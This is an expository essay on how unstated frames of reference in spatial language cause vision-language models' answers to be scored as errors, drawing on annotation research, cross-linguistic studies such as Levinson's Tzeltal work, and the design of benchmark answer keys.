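# When a model's labelled errors are differences in frame of reference

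## Background: one sentence, several frames and one answer key

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers test how well such a model understands space by showing it pictures and asking where things are. For example, they might show it a car with a ball beside it and ask which side of the car the ball is on. The model answers "right", but the stored answer is "left", so the scoring program counts an error. The ball may, however, be on the right from the camera's position and on the left for a driver sitting in the car. In that case, both answers describe the same location, but the model's answer uses the camera's left and right, while the stored answer uses the driver's.

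Current tests include cases like this. *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) discusses a prompt that asks a model to mark points in the vacant space to the right of a chair. The space to the camera's right and the space to the right of someone sitting in the chair are entirely different regions of the image. RoboBrain2.5, the model in the report, tended to use the camera's right, while people often use the chair's.

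A frame of reference is the coordinate system (an origin and axes) that gives words such as "left" and "in front of" their direction. *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) notes that people often leave their frame unstated and rely on context or cultural convention. A test with one stored answer per question still uses a particular frame, whether or not anyone thought about the choice.

### How an answer becomes the correct one

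Each item in a test pairs an input, here a picture and a question, with a gold label, the single answer stored as correct. The labels usually come from annotators, people who label or rate items. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, and divided the process into four stages. First, a team designs the task, which includes choosing the data and writing guidelines. It then recruits and trains annotators and collects their labels. Next, it checks quality, most often by calculating how much the annotators agree. Finally, it repairs what it can and adjudicates, which means deciding which labels to keep. Some teams store the answer given by an expert or by the majority of annotators.

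A program can also label the items in a spatial test, without annotators. Labels for relations such as "left of" and "behind" typically come from 3D scene data or object depth, according to *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues (2026). Whoever writes the labelling program then chooses the frame of reference for every item at once.

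Scoring is simple. If $a_i$ is the model's answer to item $i$ and $g_i$ the gold label, then over $n$ items

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i = g_i],$$

where the bracket contributes 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The reason for a mismatch has no place in the formula. It has often dropped out even earlier, at adjudication: three of the ten people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, and needed a single gold label for them all the same.

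### What a mismatch can mean

The simplest explanation for a labelled error is that the model is wrong. Suppose a question asks where the ball is relative to the car, and a second question swaps the two objects. For a viewer who has not moved, "left" must become "right", because the ball and the car cannot each be to the left of the other. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports that 64 to 93 percent of its core models' left–right and up–down errors stayed the same after such a swap.

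A label can also be an annotation error, meaning that its annotator would withdraw it on careful review because no permitted reading supports it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) attributes such errors to sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and faulty interfaces, and the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed added fatigue. The definition relies on the annotator's own judgment rather than the majority's because the two standards can give opposite results. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that ambiguity was associated with more error when labels were judged against a shared consensus label, but with less error when they were judged by the annotators' own self-evaluations (an odds ratio of 0.68); people who disagree with the majority about an ambiguous item mostly don't think they made a mistake.

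In the case of the car and the ball, the model and the label can both be right. A valid alternative reading is one that the words and context permit and that competent speakers use, though the gold label assumes a different one. Harvey and colleagues sort annotation problems into error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. An unstated frame fits their description of ambiguity, because the instructions do not contain enough information to determine the label. If the label should follow the car's own sides but the photograph hides which way the car is facing, the item is impossible in their sense, because the missing information is in the data. Clearer instructions would fix the ambiguous item, and a photograph showing which way the car faces would fix the impossible one. Replacing the annotators would fix neither, yet Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that annotation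 managers often treat all low-agreement labels as errors and refuse to pay for them.

Vagueness is different again. Two annotators may agree about every position in a picture and still disagree on whether the ball is "near" the car, because nothing fixes how near is near. No frame is at stake there; "near" carries no direction at all. Direction words do, but they have vague edges. In the COMFORT test, which Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, built to study frames of reference in vision-language models, one object circles another in steps of 10 degrees, so the scoring has to stipulate where "in front" stops. Lee and colleagues accept a half-circle of 180 degrees centred on the exact direction. They take the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no", compute

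$$p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})},$$

and count the answer as correct if $p > 0.5$ with the object inside the half-circle, or $p \le 0.5$ with the object outside it. A person with a stricter idea of "in front" would quarrel with that key when the object is 80 degrees off the axis, and would accept it at 10 degrees. A person using the opposite frame would quarrel with it at zero.

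A mismatch caused by a change of frame can look worse than one caused by vagueness. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates true errors from labels that differ but are still valid, and describes errors as less harmful when the label falls in a category next to the true one. Vagueness tends to produce these near misses. A change of frame can turn "right" into "left", which looks like a serious error on any scale of severity.

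### Three frames and one ball

The standard names for the three frames come from *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question* (Levinson, 1996), a study of spatial language across cultures. Each frame gives the position of one thing relative to another, called the reference object. In "the ball is right of the car", the reference object is the car.

A relative frame takes its axes from a viewer, such as the speaker, the camera or the addressee. In an example from *The Thaayorre think of Time Like They Talk of Space*, a guest who is told that the left glass holds wine and the right one poison should ask where the speaker was standing. An intrinsic frame takes its axes from the reference object's own front, back and sides. An absolute frame has fixed environmental axes, such as north and south. Levinson's main case is Tzeltal, a Mayan language, as spoken in Tenejapa in southern Mexico. The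 land there slopes down roughly to the north, and speakers use "uphill" for south and "downhill" for north even on level ground. A speaker might ask for the uphill one of two cups on a table.

We can compute the difference between the frames from coordinates. The viewer is at (0, −5), looking along the positive y-axis. The car is at the origin, facing the viewer, and the ball is at (1, 0). For a person or object facing in direction $f = (f_x, f_y)$, the right-hand direction is $r = (f_y, -f_x)$. The ball's offset from the car is $d = (1, 0)$. The ball is on the right if $d \cdot r$ is positive and on the left if it is negative.

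The viewer faces (0, 1), so the viewer's right is (1, 0) and $d \cdot r = 1$, which means the ball is to the right of the car in the viewer's frame. The car faces (0, −1), so its right is (−1, 0) and $d \cdot r = -1$, which means the ball is on the car's left. If the y-axis points north, the ball is also east of the car, whichever way the car or the viewer faces.

The car now turns while the ball and the viewer stay where they are. The same calculation with $f$ in place of $r$ gives "in front of" if the result is positive and "behind" if it is negative.

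| The car faces | Ball, in the viewer's frame | Ball, in the car's frame | "Is the ball to the right of the car?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the viewer | right | left | yes / no: conflicting |
| away from the viewer | right | right | yes / yes: agreeing |
| the viewer's right | right | in front | yes / no: conflicting |
| the viewer's left | right | behind | yes / no: conflicting |

An item is agreeing if the candidate frames lead to the same answer and conflicting if they lead to different answers. *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?* (2026) sorts its material similarly, by whether an object's own left or right is on the same side as the viewer's (the car facing away), on another axis (the car sideways) or on the opposite side (the car facing the viewer). Whether an item is agreeing or conflicting depends on the question as well as the scene. For example, if the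 question is whether the ball is *behind* the car while the car faces the viewer, the answer is no in both frames.

The mix of items can make a score nearly meaningless. Suppose a model locates every object perfectly and always answers from the car's side, on a yes/no test whose gold labels follow the viewer. It gets an item right when the two frames agree and wrong when they conflict. With equal numbers of each, it scores 50 percent, no better than chance. If all the cars face the camera, every ball lies directly to one side and every question asks about left or right, the frames always conflict and it scores zero. If the frames agree on every item, it scores 100 percent, and the score doesn't reveal which frame it used.

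Levinson also describes how movement affects descriptions in the three frames. If the viewer walks round to the other side, only the relative description changes. If the car alone turns, only the intrinsic one changes. If the car and ball turn together, the intrinsic description still holds, but the relative and absolute descriptions change. Varying the scene in these ways can therefore show which frame a description uses.

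The viewer in a relative frame need not be the camera. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a car, a ball and a woman looking on. From the camera's viewpoint the ball is behind the car, from the woman's it is to the left of the car, and from the car's it is to the right. All three descriptions are true at once if the ball is at (0, 1), the car faces the camera's left and the woman faces the camera's right.

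### Objects without a front

Unlike a car, a box or another ball has no front of its own, and English speakers treat trees as having none either. To say that something is "in front of" a box, a speaker has to apply the viewer's axes to the box, and languages do this in three ways. In this example, the viewer is still at (0, −5) and a box is at the origin.

| Projection | Language | Ball at (0, −1), the near side | Ball at (0, 1), the far side | Ball at (1, 0), the viewer's right |
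|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | Hausa | behind | in front | right |
| Rotated | Tamil | in front | behind | left |
| Reflected | English | in front | behind | right |

The translated projection copies the viewer's axes onto the box unchanged, so the front of the box points the way the viewer is looking. Levinson, following earlier work by the linguist Clifford Hill, reports this projection in Hausa, a West African language. A Hausa sentence that translates word for word as "the cat is in front of the tree" describes a cat that an English speaker would say is behind the tree. The rotated projection, which Levinson reports in Tamil, turns the axes through 180 degrees, as though the box were a person facing the viewer. This swaps left and right as well as front and back. The reflected projection reverses only front and back. Levinson illustrates it for English with a transparent sheet that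 has the viewer's axes written on it and is flipped over and laid on the object.

Levinson is not sure that English speakers do anything like flipping a sheet. They may keep the viewer's left and right and move only front and back onto the object. Japanese gives some support to that analysis, since it allows "in front" in both the English and the Hausa sense while left and right never change. Answers would be marked the same way under either account.

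If a test in English asks about all four directions, the car's own axes will conflict with the viewer's reflected axes on at least two of them, whichever way the car is parked. Clockwise from above, a real car's sides run front, right, back, left. The translated and rotated axes keep that order, so a car facing away from the viewer matches the translated axes on all four words, and a car facing the viewer matches the rotated ones. The reflected axes, which English speakers use, run front, left, back, right, and turning the car cannot produce that order. When the car faces the viewer, its own axes agree with the reflected ones on "in front" and "behind" but conflict on "left" and "right". When it faces away, the reverse is true.

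### When another reading is valid

Lee and colleagues' scene with the woman also shows how easily this reasoning can go too far. "Behind", "left" and "right" are each true in some frame, and so is "in front" if we translate the camera's axes onto the car. A fitting frame therefore isn't enough to justify a reading. If it were, all four possible answers would be defensible, and a model that answered at random could never be wrong.

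An answer in another frame is valid only if the words and the context permit that frame. "From the camera's viewpoint" rules out a reading based on the car's own sides, so a model that ignores the phrase has made a mistake. Smaller differences in wording can also rule out a frame. According to Levinson, "to the left of the chair" can be read in more than one frame, but "at the chair's left" cannot. The reference object matters too, because "in front of the box" has no intrinsic reading if the box has no front. Which objects have a front depends partly on the speakers. Levinson mentions Nilotic cultures in which a tree's front is the side away from its lean.

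Competent speakers have to use the reading. Whether they do is a matter of evidence, which can count against a reading even if its geometry is sound. Beller, Singmann and colleagues (2015), in *Turn around to have a look?*, asked speakers of American English about objects without a front. About 64 percent of the responses fitted reflection, 25 percent translation and under 2 percent rotation. So a fair number of English speakers would say the farther ball is "in front", but almost none would call the viewer's right "left" of a box, though this would be acceptable in Tamil. No percentage marks exactly where a rare usage becomes a mistake, so a test builder who wants a cutoff has to choose one and state it.

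The reader, human or model, also has to apply the frame consistently. One answer seldom reveals which frame someone is using. Beller and colleagues note that a person who describes a circle as "in front of the arrow" may be using reflection, rotation or the arrow's own front, so they infer frames from a whole set of items. If the viewer stays still, a relative "right of" reverses when the two objects swap places. It is also transitive, so if the ball is right of the car and the car is right of the tree, the ball is right of the tree. Intrinsic descriptions guarantee neither inference. Anyone who defends an answer as relative is therefore committed to other answers, and can be wrong about them.

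People change frames with the situation, so a consistent reader need not use one frame for everything. Levinson observes that when he looks at a car from the side, he can say that a ball is in front of the car and also that it is to the left of the car, without supposing that the ball has moved. But within the same kind of context, it is fair to expect a reader who uses the car's frame on some items to use it on items where the frames give different answers, even when doing so loses a mark.

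Spatial language makes this unusually tractable because there are few candidate readings, and each gives a definite answer from the coordinates of the scene. A researcher can write those answers down before any person or model responds. That is the only safe time to do it, because a word alone can't be converted from one frame to another afterwards. Levinson points out that nobody can work out from "the bottle is in front of the chair" whether the bottle is to the left or the right without knowing where the viewer stands.

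Most disputed labels are not based on coordinates. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement among annotators to the data, the task design and the annotators themselves, including their preferences and backgrounds, and these sources interact. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared language models' answers. More than 30 percent of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those. For the rest, nobody can list the permitted readings in advance, as one can list the sides of a car. Anyone who claims that such a label reflects another valid reading has to show from other evidence that the reading exists and that people use it.

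## How people choose a frame, and what the experiments show

The clearest evidence about which readings people use comes from scenes where the frames conflict. Carlson (1991), in *Preferences among reference systems in the use of the spatial term above*, used such scenes to study the word "above". When someone stands upright and looks at an upright object, the viewer's body, the object's own top and gravity all give the same direction for "above", so the word hardly seems to need a frame. But if a man is lying on his side, a fly over his ribs is above him by gravity, while a fly just beyond the top of his head is above him along his own axis.

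Carlson ran six experiments in which people rated or produced descriptions of pictures. When the viewer's axis agreed with gravity, people overwhelmingly preferred that shared direction to the object's own. Carlson then had viewers tilt their heads or bodies so that their own axis no longer agreed with gravity, and the viewers preferred gravity.

In 1993 Carlson-Radvansky and David Irwin reported experiments in which some participants lay down. They found that the use of "above" depended on how many of the three frames it fitted, so a frame that people don't choose can still affect how acceptable a description sounds. In a follow-up, *Reference Frame Activation during Spatial Term Assignment*, they asked whether people use a single frame from the start or several at once. Dobnik, Kelleher and Howes, in *Local Alignment of Frame of Reference Assignment in English and Swedish Dialogue*, summarize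 research in which several frames compete and the region that a word picks out is a weighted blend of them. The weights depend on the word. Gravity counts heavily for "above" and "below", while the reference object's own sides, if it has any, have an advantage for "left" or "behind".

The purpose of a request also affects which frame people choose. Carlson describes a study by Cox and Isard in which children aged about six and ten placed a doll near a car that faced away from them. When the experimenter asked them to put the doll in front of the car, they tended to put it at the car's own front, on the far side. When they had to place it so they could pretend to photograph the doll and the car, they put it on the near side. That instruction didn't contain the words "in front of", so it doesn't show how the children understood them. But a third instruction combined the photograph with "in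 front of the car", and the children's answers split between the two sides.

### The rotation task

Levinson's work on Tzeltal described how people talk about space. In *Linguistic and non linguistic coding of spatial arrays*, Brown and Levinson (1993) tested whether people also remember space that way, using a task that didn't require them to describe anything. A participant studied three toy animals standing in a row across a table, all facing the same way. The experimenter took the animals away. After 30 seconds the participant walked about six metres to a second table and faced the opposite direction. The experimenter handed over the animals and said, "Make it again, just the same."

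Suppose the first row is pig, sheep, cow from left to right, and the animals face left, which is north. After the half turn, north is on the participant's right. Someone who remembers the row by left and right puts the pig on the left again, and it now faces south. Someone who remembers it by fixed directions puts the pig on the right, facing north.

| Rebuilt row, left to right | Animals face | Direction | Order |
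|---|---|---|---|
| pig, sheep, cow | left (south) | relative | relative |
| cow, sheep, pig | right (north) | absolute | absolute |
| pig, sheep, cow | right (north) | absolute | relative |
| sheep, cow, pig | right (north) | absolute | error |

Participants aren't told whether to preserve left and right or north and south, so Brown and Levinson scored the first row in the table as relative and the second as absolute, and treated neither as wrong. But the sheep belongs in the middle under either frame, so a row with the cow there is a memory error. With three animals all facing one way or the other, there are twelve possible rows. Eight have the wrong animal in the middle, and only two are consistent with a single frame in both direction and order.

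Each person did five trials. Brown and Levinson scored the direction of the animals as

$$\text{RA} = 100 \times \frac{\text{number of absolute responses}}{\text{number of trials}},$$

and classified people with scores of 0 to 30 as relative coders and those with scores of 70 to 100 as absolute coders. Anyone in between was "untypable". In practice a person had to give the same kind of answer at least four times out of five. Someone who chose the direction by tossing a coin would have about a 19 percent chance of ending up in each of the two groups.

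Of the 27 Tzeltal speakers, 20 were absolute coders, two were relative coders and five were untypable. Tossing a coin for each answer would have produced about five absolute coders. Of the 37 Dutch speakers, 35 were relative coders, two were untypable and none was absolute. *Semantic Typology and Spatial Conceptualization* (Pederson, Danziger and colleagues, 1998) extended the comparison to other languages. Japanese speakers behaved like the Dutch, while speakers of Longgu, from the Solomon Islands, and Arrernte, from central Australia, behaved like the Tzeltal speakers.

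Brown and Levinson had tested 40 Dutch people but left three out. Two had pointed the animals the same way on every trial, whichever way the original row faced. In a parallel study with speakers of Yucatec, another Mayan language, 10 out of 16 people did this. People who did this may have thought that "the same" meant the same animals in the same order, with direction irrelevant. The third person had trouble telling left from right and gave many "absolute" answers across the tasks. This shows a weakness in the scoring, because with only two directions, a slip by someone using the relative frame looks like a correct answer in the absolute one. Repeated trials help, because occasional slips should produce a mixture of answers, but they don't help much with a person who consistently reverses left and right.

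Mistakes can also provide evidence about the frame people use. Tzeltal has separate words for "uphill" and "downhill" but a single word for both directions across the slope. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* reports that Tzeltal speakers make more errors on spatial tasks laid out from east to west, which is roughly across the slope. We would expect this if they remember positions in the terms their language provides. Confusion between left and right would not explain why the compass direction of the layout mattered.

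### The dispute over landmarks

Brown and Levinson concluded that a person's language influences how they remember space. Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, suspected that the surroundings explained the results. The Tzeltal speakers had done the task outdoors, on a hill beside a large house, and the Dutch speakers in a laboratory. Li and Gleitman therefore varied the setting and tested only University of Pennsylvania students who spoke no language but English. When eight such students described photographs to one another in pairs, 82 percent of their descriptions were relative, 18 percent were intrinsic and none was absolute.

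Ten students did the rotation task in a bare room with the blinds down, and their answers were overwhelmingly relative, like those of the Dutch. Another ten did it with the blinds up and a view of the university library, and 20 did it on a lawn surrounded by buildings. In both settings, about half the students gave relative answers and half absolute, and almost every student gave the same kind throughout. The difference from the blinds-down group was statistically significant for the lawn (p = 0.035) but narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for the room with a view (p = 0.056).

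Li and Gleitman then put a pair of toy ducks on a paper lake at one end of each table. When the ducks were on the student's right at both tables, the students rebuilt the row by left and right, and the results looked like the Dutch results. When the ducks were at the south end of both tables, the students kept the compass direction, and the results looked like the Tzeltal results. Each version had 20 participants.

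Many students noticed that the instruction was ambiguous. With landmarks in view, about 70 percent asked what "the same" meant, compared with 20 percent when the blinds were down. The experimenter replied, "Just make it the same." Li and Gleitman argue that people given an ambiguous instruction guess what the speaker probably means, and that the way their community usually talks about space is a good clue. If so, the Dutch and Tzeltal results show how two communities interpret a vague request, and they don't show that either community is unable to think in the other frame.

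Li and Gleitman also compare the task with older experiments in which rats learned to find food in a maze before the experimenter rotated either the maze or the rat. A rat could then repeat the same turn or head for the same place in the room, and its choice depended on the landmarks available. One of the rat's choices was wrong because the experimenter had put the food in only one place, but nothing comparable made either row of animals wrong in the task.

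Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002), in *Returning the tables*, replied that the supposed difference in settings did not exist. The Arrernte speakers had given their absolute answers in a windowless room, and the Tzeltal speakers had worked under a low veranda with a restricted view. Levinson and colleagues also ran the task outside a Dutch university canteen, at a spot with a different large building on each side. The 20 students they tested there averaged 0.60 absolute answers out of five, compared with 0.55 for Dutch people tested indoors. Of the students tested on the Pennsylvania lawn, 35 percent had given no absolute answers and 40 percent had given only absolute answers.

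Levinson and colleagues suspected that Li and Gleitman's American version was too transparent. In the standard procedure Levinson's group used, participants choose the right three animals from four at the second table, so they concentrate on which animals they saw and in what order. Li and Gleitman gave the students only the right three, which left them free to wonder about direction. To test this, Levinson's group repeated the duck experiment with the ducks at the same compass end of both tables. Ten people who received three animals followed the ducks on an average of 3.8 trials out of five, while another ten who had to choose from four followed them on an average of 1.0.

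The duck experiment also has a problem with its labels. A person who places the animals facing the ducks may be thinking "facing the ducks" rather than "facing south", and after a half turn both can lead to the same row. "Facing the ducks" is an intrinsic description because it concerns the arrangement of the objects, and English and Dutch speakers use such descriptions all the time. A quarter turn separates the two. A row that keeps its compass direction must then point towards or away from the participant, while a row facing the ducks can still run across the table. Levinson and colleagues used the quarter turn to argue that Li and Gleitman's "absolute" answers were intrinsic.

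The reply is convincing about the ducks but less so about the lawn. Levinson and colleagues changed both the people and the number of animals in the lawn experiment, so we can't tell which change removed the split. They acknowledge that they couldn't test their explanation because they had failed to reproduce the result it was meant to explain. The Tzeltal speakers in 1993 had also been given only the three animals they needed and still showed a strong preference, so the easier task did not by itself prevent one.

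Levinson and colleagues want to know what people do without reflecting, so for them a participant who asks about direction has spoiled the measurement. Li and Gleitman treat the question as evidence that the person has both solutions in mind. Their results make it hard to claim that speaking English confines anyone to left and right, but don't show whether language helps to set the default. Li and Gleitman allow that a habit of saying "west" rather than "left" may have some influence.

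### Preference and ability

The rotation task can't show what people are unable to do, because someone who has only one usable frame and someone who has two but prefers one may both give the same answer five times. Li, Abarbanell and Papafragou (2005) made this point in *Spatial Reasoning Skills in Tenejapan Mayans*, arguing that the earlier research had tested preference, not ability.

In 2011 they and Gleitman published a set of experiments in which Tzeltal speakers had to find a single correct answer. In one, a participant memorized a card with two coloured dots, put it in a closed box and carried it to a second table, making a half turn on the way. The box either turned with the participant or kept its orientation to the room. The participant then had to choose the card that matched the one in the box, so the box's orientation determined the right answer. Tzeltal speakers could do both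 versions, and those whose box turned with them did slightly better. In another experiment people memorized a path with one, two or three segments, and longer paths caused more trouble when the answer depended on the surroundings than when it depended on the participant's body.

Bohnemeyer and Levinson, in *Framing Whorf*, accept that Tzeltal speakers solved these tasks but deny that they needed a relative frame. A participant holding the box could remember that the red dot was near their left hand. The left hand is then the reference object, and the description is intrinsic. Tzeltal speakers can describe locations this way, even though they don't speak of a building "to the left of the cathedral", which would require a relative frame. Bohnemeyer and Levinson add that the comparison was uneven, since people can feel where their hands are but have to keep track of the room as they turn.

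The preference is not in doubt. According to Bohnemeyer and Levinson, Li and her co-workers got the same result when they repeated the original rotation task. Success on a test with one correct answer doesn't contradict the preference, just as being able to write with the left hand doesn't make a right-handed person left-handed. But such success shows only that the person can solve the test somehow. If "near my left hand" is enough to solve it, a correct answer is little evidence that the person can use a viewer's left to locate one object relative to another.

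Some evidence suggests real difficulty. Brown and Levinson asked 27 Tzeltal speakers whether small shapes matched parts of a larger figure. Even after training, the speakers accepted more than 60 percent of the mirror-image shapes as matches, and only seven people consistently rejected them. Bohnemeyer and Levinson cite a related experiment in which 13 of 16 Tzeltal speakers still accepted mirror images after explicit instruction, while Dutch speakers reliably told them apart. Here the experimenters had explained which answer they wanted, so a preference for another reading is a much weaker explanation. But the results concern mirror images, and a person could struggle with those and still manage "left of the tree" in an ordinary scene.

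Haun and colleagues (2011) tried to train Dutch speakers and speakers of Hai//om, a Khoisan language of Namibia whose speakers favour fixed directions, to use each other's system. Children in both groups had difficulty rebuilding arrays in the frame their language did not favour. The Hai//om speakers' preference for fixed directions became stronger when the number of objects rose from three to eight. *Competing perspectives on frames of reference in language and thought* (2018) presents five experiments intended to reconcile the children's difficulty with the finding that English and Tzeltal speakers can use both systems. A group's failure to learn another frame under one training procedure is weak evidence that nobody in the group can use it.

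Bohnemeyer and Levinson also reject the idea that people interpret "make it the same" by working out which words the experimenter would have used. They argue that someone who has to set up a desk, computer and phone "the same way" against the opposite wall would do the first thing that came to mind, without asking whether this meant left-to-right or north-to-south. That fits the students who worked with the blinds down, most of whom asked nothing, but not the students on the lawn, most of whom did ask. People seem to notice the ambiguity when the surroundings make the second solution obvious, and otherwise they may not realize they have made a choice.

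Later cross-linguistic work complicates the match between language and memory. Bohnemeyer and co-authors compared communities whose speech doesn't strongly favour either relative or fixed directions. In almost all of them, people rebuilding stationary arrangements used the surroundings more often than their own left and right. One proposed explanation is that people have a weak, innate preference for the surroundings, which a culture can override by teaching "left" and "right". Another is that everyone has intrinsic frames, while relative and absolute frames have to develop within a culture. If the innate preference is real, the Dutch and English habit of using left and right needs special explanation, and the use of the surroundings does not.

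### Mixing frames in one description

Even people with a strong preference do not stay in one frame. *Why do speakers mix perspectives?* (Tversky, Lee and Mainwaring, 1999) reviews studies in which people described places such as a town. They could describe the place as a traveller moving through it would see it, with things on "your" left or right, or as seen from above, using north and south. About half of the descriptions mixed perspectives.

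When people mixed views, they often did so according to the layout. One town had landmarks of very different sizes, and people typically described it from above. They typically switched to the traveller's view for its central square, where the landmarks were similar in size and there was an obvious path.

Readers slow down when a description switches perspective. Lee and Tversky had people read three sentences about a place, such as a Mayan temple complex, followed by a fourth in the same perspective or a different one. After three sentences with compass directions, another compass sentence took 471 milliseconds per syllable to read, while a sentence from the traveller's view took 585. After three sentences from the traveller's view, another of the same kind took 328 milliseconds per syllable and a compass sentence took 560. The delay was smaller when readers went on to judge statements about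 the place as true or false. In earlier studies it had disappeared once people knew the layout well, and they could then answer questions from either perspective equally quickly and accurately.

Tversky and colleagues suggest that speakers switch frames despite the effort because staying in one frame takes effort too. "Left" and "right", for instance, are slower to work out than "front" and "back", and switching may let the speaker avoid them. They also describe an experiment in which American and Japanese participants played secret agents and had to identify one of two identical objects on a map. Participants took their partner's perspective more than 90 percent of the time when writing to tell the partner which object mattered, more than 60 percent when asking the partner a question about it, and still about 40 percent when writing a note to themselves.

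Only the writer would read the notes, so consideration for the partner can't explain them. Tversky and colleagues think the writers were using the other person as a landmark, because saying "near" the partner is easier than working out left and right. A description that fits someone else's viewpoint therefore doesn't prove that the speaker was trying to take that viewpoint.

### When partners use different frames

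In the rotation task the experimenter refused to explain what "the same" meant, but in conversation a partner can answer such questions. Dobnik and colleagues studied conversations about a picture of mugs on a table. The two participants saw the table from opposite ends, and a third figure, Katie, stood at the side. Each participant's picture lacked some mugs that the other could see, and the pair had to find the differences by typing messages. Two pairs wrote in English and four in Swedish, for a total of 1,392 turns.

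No frame dominated in the Swedish conversations. Of the turns with a spatial description, 39 percent used the writer's viewpoint, 36 percent the partner's, 19 percent Katie's, and 14 percent directions fixed by the scene. These add up to more than 100 percent because one turn could contain several frames. Pairs tended to keep a frame for a few turns and then change, often when they moved to a different part of the table or when the other person took over describing. Because there were only six pairs, the exact proportions may reflect personal style as much as language.

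The participants often named their frame, even when it had not changed. One English message placed a yellow cup "on my right your left", which sounds redundant but leaves no ambiguity. Others relied on the partner to ask. In one Swedish conversation, a participant took over describing the mugs from their partner and wrote that one was to the right, without saying whose right. The partner asked, "right for you or me?", got an answer and found the mug.

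Asking whose perspective a speaker was using did not always prevent confusion. In another Swedish conversation, one participant proposed continuing along the left side of the table, and the partner asked whose perspective this was. The participant answered "Katie's", meaning only that they should start near Katie, but was still using their own left and right. The partner took the answer to mean Katie's left, and for several turns the two contradicted each other about where a red mug stood. They recovered when the partner announced that from now on they would use the other's perspective.

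## How answer keys treat the choice of frame

When one partner in Dobnik's conversations wrote "to the right", the other could ask whose right. A model taking a test usually can't ask, so whoever writes the answer key has to decide in advance how to handle the choice of frame. They can assume one frame without stating it, name a frame in the question, accept any answer that is true in a valid frame, or drop items that people dispute. Each rule leads to different scoring mistakes.

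### Assuming one frame

*CLEVR* (2016), a large set of questions about computer-generated scenes, defines all its directions relative to the camera. It projects the camera's line of sight onto the ground and calls that direction "behind", so the farther of two objects is behind the nearer one. It defines the other three directions similarly and calls the definition unambiguous. The questions don't mention the camera. One sample question asks about a cylinder left of a brown metal thing that is left of a big sphere, and the reader has to assume whose left is meant.

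This does little harm with cubes, spheres and cylinders, because they have no left or right of their own. But it still counts some ordinary English as wrong, since a minority of the English speakers' responses in Beller and colleagues' experiment put the farther object "in front". *SURDS* (2024), a test based on driving scenes, uses that convention. Its instructions specify positions from the camera's perspective and define the object farther from the camera as more forward. Both rules use the camera, but if two cars are ahead on the road, the farther one is in front by the *SURDS* rule and behind by the *CLEVR* rule, so naming the viewer doesn't settle which car is in front.

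The rule does more harm when the scene contains things with fronts. *AlloEgo-VLM* compares nine earlier datasets, and five of them don't specify the frame in their questions. Those five include all four datasets that use only the viewer's frame, two of which consist of ordinary photographs.

Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, photographed everyday scenes and labelled them all from the camera's view. They kept people out of the pictures for privacy, and note that this also avoids doubts about a person's own left and right. But the captions include a table to the left of a chair, and a chair also has its own left side. Many of the left–right pairs consist of a photograph and its mirror image. If the chair faces the camera in both, someone who uses the chair's own sides will always match the caption to the wrong picture, however well they see the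 scene. Hoehing and colleagues argue that very high human scores show the test isn't ambiguous. The scores suggest that few people read the captions that way, but the average could be high even if the two readings conflict on a handful of items.

Scoring answers against only one frame can also give a model credit for a mistake. Suppose a car faces the camera and a ball is on the camera's right. A model that uses the car's frame should answer "left", but if it misreads the car as facing away, it will answer "right" and match an answer key that uses the viewer's frame.

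### Naming the frame

*Can Transformers Capture Spatial Relations between Objects?* (Wen, Jayaraman and Gao, 2024) found labels from both frames in SpatialSense, an older collection of photographs labelled by crowd workers. In one photograph, a bass is on a man's own left but appears to the right of him from the camera's view. The workers had received no precise definitions, so Wen and colleagues wrote some and relabelled 7,254 statements. "Left" now means left from the labeller's view, and "in front of" means at a smaller depth. Labellers skip a left–right pair if the objects differ too much in depth or height. Wen and colleagues included the definitions in the prompt when they tested vision-language models, so a model that answered from the man's point of view had failed to follow an instruction.

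A definition that removes ambiguity can also exclude ordinary usage. Wen and colleagues say that one thing is "in" another only if the second at least partly encloses the first, which makes "boy in snow" false. That label is fair only to a model that has the definition in its prompt. Definitions also need proofreading. The printed list defines "under" as higher than the other object, while the prompt correctly has "lower".

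*Rel3D* (Goyal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) let crowd workers choose a frame and then inferred which one they had used. Workers read a description such as "person to the left of car" and arranged 3D objects to fit it. They then saw the scene from another viewpoint and said whether the description still held. A "yes" meant that they had used the car's frame, and a "no" meant the observer's. *Rel3D* splits each of five directional relations into two versions, one per frame, so its labels allow both readings and keep them distinct. It also records how often people chose each frame. Across objects, the choices for "left" and "right" had a correlation of 0.79, while those for "in front of" and "behind" had a correlation of only 0.4. For cameras, people's choices for "in front of" and "behind" were very different.

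A wrong answer is much easier to interpret when the question names the frame. *FrameEvidence* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asks in Chinese about the same two objects from the camera's heading, from a named object's orientation and along an axis of the scene. The questions state which way counts as forward. GPT-5.6, the best model tested, got all three answers right for only 5 of 48 sets of images. A preference for another frame doesn't excuse those failures, because the questions leave no choice of frame.

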